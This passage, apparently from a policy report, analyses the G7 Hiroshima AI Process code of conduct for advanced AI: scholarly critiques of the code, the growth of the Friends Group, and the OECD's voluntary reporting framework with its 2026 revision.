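The ministers called the package "the first successful international framework" of principles and a code for advanced AI. The claim holds only for advanced AI, since the OECD AI Principles came first. The ministers also adopted a work plan for Italy's presidency in 2024. Under the plan, they would seek support from more governments, launch a website listing organisations that commit to the code, and propose ways to monitor what those organisations do. The monitoring work later led to the OECD's reporting framework.

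### How useful the texts are

The main complaint about the code is that nobody can enforce it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), two legal scholars in Japan, make this complaint in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, but argue that the code can still serve as "common guidance" for the G7. Companies may follow it as good practice or to prepare for regulation, and may refer to it in contracts. Courts may consider it in liability cases. Governments can also borrow from it when they write their own rules. If several do so, their rules will have more in common and companies will spend less on meeting the same requirement twice.

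Habuka and Socol de la Osa wrote an earlier version of the analysis, *Shaping Global AI Governance*, for CSIS, a Washington think tank, with funding from Microsoft. They reported that Japan had already built the principles into its AI Guidelines for Business, and suggested that the EU could likewise use the code when drawing up codes of practice under the AI Act. But they found that the code "lacks specificity" and proposed a shared glossary, standard formats for transparency and incident reports, risk categories, and certification for high-risk systems.

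Their criticism weakens their own case for the code, because the EU and Japan could both copy a duty to take "appropriate measures" and still require different tests. They also found considerable overlap between the code and existing policies across the G7, but this is weak evidence of the code's influence, because its drafters could draw on many of those policies.

Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024) were more positive. In *Securing the Future of GenAI*, a report on a workshop that Google helped organise, they wrote that the code stands out among AI principles for its "relative specificity" about who should do what. They thought this might be why companies had taken it up quickly, and pointed to Anthropic's statement in November 2023 that the code would inform its practices. Both assessments can be right, because the code is more detailed than the OECD's five values of 2019 but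 vaguer than a law that an inspector has to apply.

In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) compare six policies more precisely. They took 100 indicators of what a developer might disclose about a model and counted how many matched a disclosure requirement in each policy. "Upstream" indicators concern what goes into building a model, such as data, labour and computing power.

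| Policy | Status in February 2024 | Matching indicators | Of which upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, negotiated | 30 | 9 |
| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Binding, proposed | 20 | 10 |
| G7 code of conduct | Voluntary | 12 | 0 |
| Canada's code of conduct | Voluntary | 9 | 1 |
| White House commitments | Voluntary | 7 | 0 |
| US executive order on AI | Binding | 5 | 0 |

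The G7 code scored higher than the other two voluntary texts and the executive order, under which companies report only to the government. It covered less than half as much as the AI Act. The code received a zero for upstream disclosure because it lists transparency as only one of several measures that developers could take with data. The G7 had supported "appropriate transparency of training datasets" in the guiding principles, but Bommasani and colleagues scored the code, which is weaker on this point than the principles it was supposed to spell out. Their count measures only how many subjects a policy covers, and a company can ignore a voluntary requirement altogether.

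Cupać (2025), in *The Gender Code*, found that neither the principles nor the code explicitly mentions gender, and that the code does not call for diverse development teams. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, by contrast, has a whole policy area on gender, and the AI Act refers to gender equality. Cupać accepts that readers can infer some protection from the G7's general language on fairness and non-discrimination. The code also tells developers to consider harmful bias, but lets them decide which groups to test for. The G7 named children as a group to protect elsewhere in the code, so it could have named women without changing the style of the text.

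The Government of Japan has defended the general wording as necessary for people with different perspectives to agree. Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's AI Strategy Council, told the government that including "a certain level of specificity" was a great achievement in these circumstances. Matsuo also stressed the speed of the process, which produced the framework in about seven months. The EU took more than two and a half years from the Commission's proposal to reach political agreement on the AI Act, a week after the G7's December meeting, but its process produced an enforceable law.

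Speed is a good argument for a voluntary text in 2023. It is a weaker argument for leaving "advanced AI systems" undefined, because the G7 could have defined the term without making the code binding. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest a better reason: the G7 probably wanted the code to keep up with new kinds of models.

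## How the code has been put into practice, 2024 to 2026

Winning support from more governments and finding a way to monitor what developers did with the code were the two large jobs left by the digital ministers' work plan for 2024. To win support, Japan set up the Friends Group, whose members support the Hiroshima AI Process. For monitoring, the G7 turned to the OECD, which designed a questionnaire for companies. Iida promoted both the group and the questionnaire, and became chair of the group.

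### A wider circle of governments

Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, launched the Friends Group in May 2024 at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting, where governments also revised the OECD AI Principles. The group began with 49 countries and regions, including the G7 members. Iida counted 58 in October 2025, and by March 2026 there were 66, according to the *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

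A government that joins the group declares support for the spirit of the process but takes on no duty to change its laws or make its companies follow the code. The group's growth is a success for Japanese diplomacy, but it is weak evidence that anyone has changed how they develop AI.

The group's membership partly addresses Amrita Choudhury's complaint in Kyoto that the G7 was an exclusive club. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria had joined by October 2025, though China had not. But the newcomers joined after the G7 had finished its texts, so they could only endorse them. Brazil, whose diplomat in Kyoto had wanted to build momentum at the UN, attended the group's 2026 meeting as an observer.

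Senior officials from about 40 countries and regions attended the Friends Group's first in-person meeting, in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025, according to *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025), a notice from the Japanese research institute NICT. They presented their AI policies and heard from the OECD, the World Bank and Japan's aid agency, JICA. The hosts also announced a Partners' Community of companies and international organisations, whose members help governments understand the process and encourage more developers to report on how they apply the code. *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 16 founding members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the World Bank. A year later, the community had 38 members.

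The second meeting took place in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. Nine countries sent ministers, but only 34 of the 66 members took part. Attendance had fallen even though the group had grown. Sanae Takaichi, who had presented Japan's first AI principles at Takamatsu in 2016, was now prime minister. In her message to the meeting, she called AI "a cornerstone of our national growth strategy" (Takaichi, 2026, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*).

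It is unclear whether Iida chaired either meeting, because the accounts of the 2025 and 2026 meetings don't identify a chair. The ministry's account of the 2026 meeting lists the ministers, the main speakers and the moderators of the four discussion rooms, but does not mention Iida. Takuo Imagawa, the vice-minister for policy coordination, gave the ministry's presentation at the 2026 meeting.

By May 2025 Iida was an adviser to the ministry. That June he moderated at least two sessions at the Internet Governance Forum in Norway, one on global AI governance and one on an OECD toolkit that will help governments apply the AI Principles. In November he briefed a Japanese study group on digital governance.

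### The Action Plan of 2026

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) ended its March meeting with an Action Plan for the following year. The plan's projects are all voluntary. Some concern AI governance, and others aim to help countries use AI.

Singapore and Japan are comparing the code of conduct with ASEAN's AI guide. This project comes close to the interoperability Iida wanted in 2023. In his slides, Iida describes the two texts as different in structure, since ASEAN's also advises governments, but much the same in their main content. If officials can match them point by point, a company could use the same work to follow both.

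Thailand's foreign ministry planned a workshop with the OECD to test a prototype of the toolkit. Adobe proposed a seminar on metadata that records where content came from, and SaferAI, a European non-profit, planned one on modelling large-scale risks from the most capable systems.

But much of the plan describes what members were already doing. Anthropic listed its published safety evaluations, Autodesk listed its 40 or more "transparency cards" for AI features, and KDDI listed a website it had already set up. Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt are the only governments named as project leaders, and the group set no common budget or targets.

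The plan also meets only some of the requests from poorer countries. At the June 2025 session on AI governance, Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry asked for affordable computing power, training data in more languages and help with skills, according to the captions in IGF's *Open Forum #30 High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025). The Action Plan helps most with skills, through courses from the World Bank, JICA and others. It offers much less help with computing power, mainly through a United Nations Development Programme project for 14 governments.

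### The reporting framework

In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 ministers committed to monitoring how organisations apply the code. Their working group, now under Italy's presidency, asked the OECD to develop a mechanism for this, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and opened the final version in February 2025. Seventeen organisations helped shape it, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, SaferAI and the French developer Mistral AI.

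Iida spoke about this work at the Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh in December 2024. The sound was poor, but the IGF captions record him as saying that "enforcement is very important" and that he and his colleagues were working very hard on it. He then asked Audrey Plonk of the OECD to speak on his behalf. Plonk said that public reports would turn voluntary commitments from "nice words on paper" into information that policymakers could use, and would let people compare like with like. If the captions are right, "enforcement" was a strong word for a system in which companies choose whether to report and the OECD publishes their answers without assessing them.

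The questionnaire has 39 questions in seven sections, which together cover the code's eleven actions. Iida's slides give an example from each section, paraphrased here:

| Section | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How do you define or classify AI risks? |
| Risk management and information security | What do you do about risks and vulnerabilities throughout a system's life? |
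| Transparency reporting | How do you share information about risks with different groups? |
| Governance and incident management | Do you tell users or the public about your risk management policies? |
| Content authentication and provenance | Do you use labels, watermarks or similar methods to help users identify AI-generated content? |
| Safety research and investment | How do you support research on identifying AI-generated content? |
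| Human and global interests | Do you support education that helps people understand AI? |

The OECD published 19 reports in spring 2025, and TELUS Digital of Canada added a twentieth in June. Seven of the 20 came from Japan, six from the United States, two each from Canada and Germany, and one each from Israel, Romania and South Korea. Iida's slides list ten of the organisations as developers, including Google, OpenAI and NTT, and seven as deployers, such as Rakuten and Salesforce. They list the other three as advisory and research firms, although one, Fayston Preparatory in South Korea, is a school. Anthropic's report is 10 pages long, OpenAI's is 30 and Microsoft's is 60.

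Few others followed. There were 24 reports by late November 2025. *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), a page by the American policy group CAIDP, gives a total of 25 by 4 May 2026. The slides also mention more than 20 further reports that organisations had started, so most of those were still unpublished in May 2026.

None of the first 24 reports came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, although all three governments had agreed the code. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the questionnaire had filled it in. Meta was not among the first 20 to report, even though its representative in Riyadh had called the company an early adopter of the code.

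### What the companies and their readers thought

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025; HAIP is short for Hiroshima AI Process) draws on interviews with staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations, seven of them Japanese companies and four American. Several interviewees found the form too long and repetitive, and many did not understand the purpose of some questions. Some did not know whether to describe a particular model or the whole company, or whether to answer as a developer or as a user of AI. Several Japanese companies had trouble explaining the exercise to their departments, partly because few people had heard of it.

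Many interviewees also said that writing the report had helped departments coordinate. OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, a summary of the first reports, similarly mentions clearer roles and better communication between technical, legal and executive teams. This is plausible, because someone has to collect answers from all of them. But the evidence comes from organisations that finished a report, so it reveals little about why others gave up or never started. The 11 companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed were also mostly large.

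Iida opened a meeting at the University of Tokyo on 3 June 2025 at which the researchers discussed their findings with companies and officials. They showed a sample ranking of the reports, and some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues came to agree that simple rankings would put companies off and encourage them to write for the score. The worry is reasonable, since a polished report doesn't prove that a system is safe. But the objections came from a meeting where many participants represented companies that would have been ranked, and customers choosing between AI suppliers need some way to compare them.

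Later that month, Iida told the forum in Norway that there was a lot to learn from the 20 reports but that they were a "little bit difficult to read and understand".

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, explain some of the difficulty. They reviewed 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. A reader comparing two reports might therefore learn about one company's main product and another's general policies. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents, which companies can change or delete.

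Most answers were also hard to check. Organisations often did not say which measures they had already taken and which they were planning or trying out. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Bogen and colleagues found that some developers under intense public scrutiny gave less detail than others and referred readers to their own published policies instead.

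The form was partly the cause, because many questions required organisations to say only whether they did something. On content provenance, for example, a company that watermarks every image its model produces and one that labels the output of a single app could both truthfully answer yes. Readers would not learn how much content is marked, or whether the mark survives editing, unless the company chose to add this.

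### A lighter form

There is a good case for a shorter questionnaire. Eighteen of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues reviewed had at least 250 employees. Smaller firms have fewer people to spare for a long report, and a firm that builds an app on someone else's model may know little about how the developer trained it. Fixed-choice questions would save these firms time and give readers answers they could count and compare, but those answers could be even less informative than vague written ones.

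The OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. OECD (2026) described it as streamlined, with a particular focus on small and medium-sized enterprises. According to Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, the new form replaces open-ended questions with structured ones and has separate questions for model developers, application providers and deployers. It also includes questions about AI agents and about systemic risks, with indicative thresholds.

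Saeri and colleagues still found an important gap in the form, which has no questions about which AI risks organisations face or which of their measures deals with which risk. A company could describe its whole risk management process without naming one risk. On provenance, for example, it could report that it uses watermarks without saying whether they are meant to address fraud, disinformation or something else.

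This criticism is based on the form's wording, not on completed reports, but the researchers' main study suggests that companies seldom volunteer the information. They examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the 100 largest, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Seventy-one reported some protective measures but rarely connected them to specific risks. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed, so it is better evidence about big companies in general than about the developers the G7 had in mind in 2023.

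Closing the gap need not make the form much longer. A small firm with a customer service chatbot could name two risks, such as wrong answers and leaks of personal data, and its main precaution against each. Saeri and colleagues propose that large companies report on a short common list of risks, plus others that depend on their sector and role in AI. A bank would cover fraud, for example, but would not have to report on how a developer trained the model it uses.

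They also compare AI reporting with climate reporting, which began with voluntary and inconsistent disclosures. One study they cite found that British listed companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers after the government required them to report. The comparison supports the OECD's effort to settle on a common format, but the cut followed a legal requirement to report, which the G7 code does not impose.

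Organisations had until 1 September 2026 to submit the new form if they wanted to be in the OECD's next review (OECD, 2026).

### From managing risk to spreading use

By the time the first reports appeared, the G7 was paying more attention to AI adoption. At their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the leaders issued a statement on AI with four themes: use by governments, use by smaller companies, energy, and partnerships with developing countries. Iida's slides list two references to the Hiroshima process. The leaders wanted to draw on its results for tools that would strengthen trust between businesses and consumers, and they listed the Friends Group among initiatives for working with developing countries. The process, which had been the G7's main project on AI in 2023, was now one of several means of encouraging adoption. The OECD's choice of small firms as the main audience for version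 2.0 fits the same priorities.

A technology memorandum between Japan and the United States, which Iida also presented in November 2025, shows a similar change. Interoperability remained a goal, but it was now part of a plan to promote AI exports and policies that favour innovation. The two governments wanted to understand each other's AI guidelines better and to harmonise practices where they could, so that companies could work under both sets of guidelines.

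Iida probably saw little contradiction in this. He said in Norway that the ultimate aim of governance was to use AI "as much as possible, but also without concern", and he had made much the same argument in Kyoto. But people may stop worrying either because a system is safer or because its developer has reassured them, and reports that outsiders cannot verify do little to help them tell the difference.

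At the same session, Iida praised how the European Commission was drafting a code of practice under the AI Act. He said that the process was very open, that Japanese companies had sent in comments, and that the current text reflected many of them. Juha Heikkilä of the Commission said that the EU takes part in international talks to promote its own goals and to avoid signing up to anything that conflicts with its regulation. This helps explain why European officials had been reluctant to endorse soft law in 2023. It also suggests that Japanese companies selling AI in Europe had at least as much to gain from commenting on the EU's code as on the G7's, because the EU's code is tied to a binding law.
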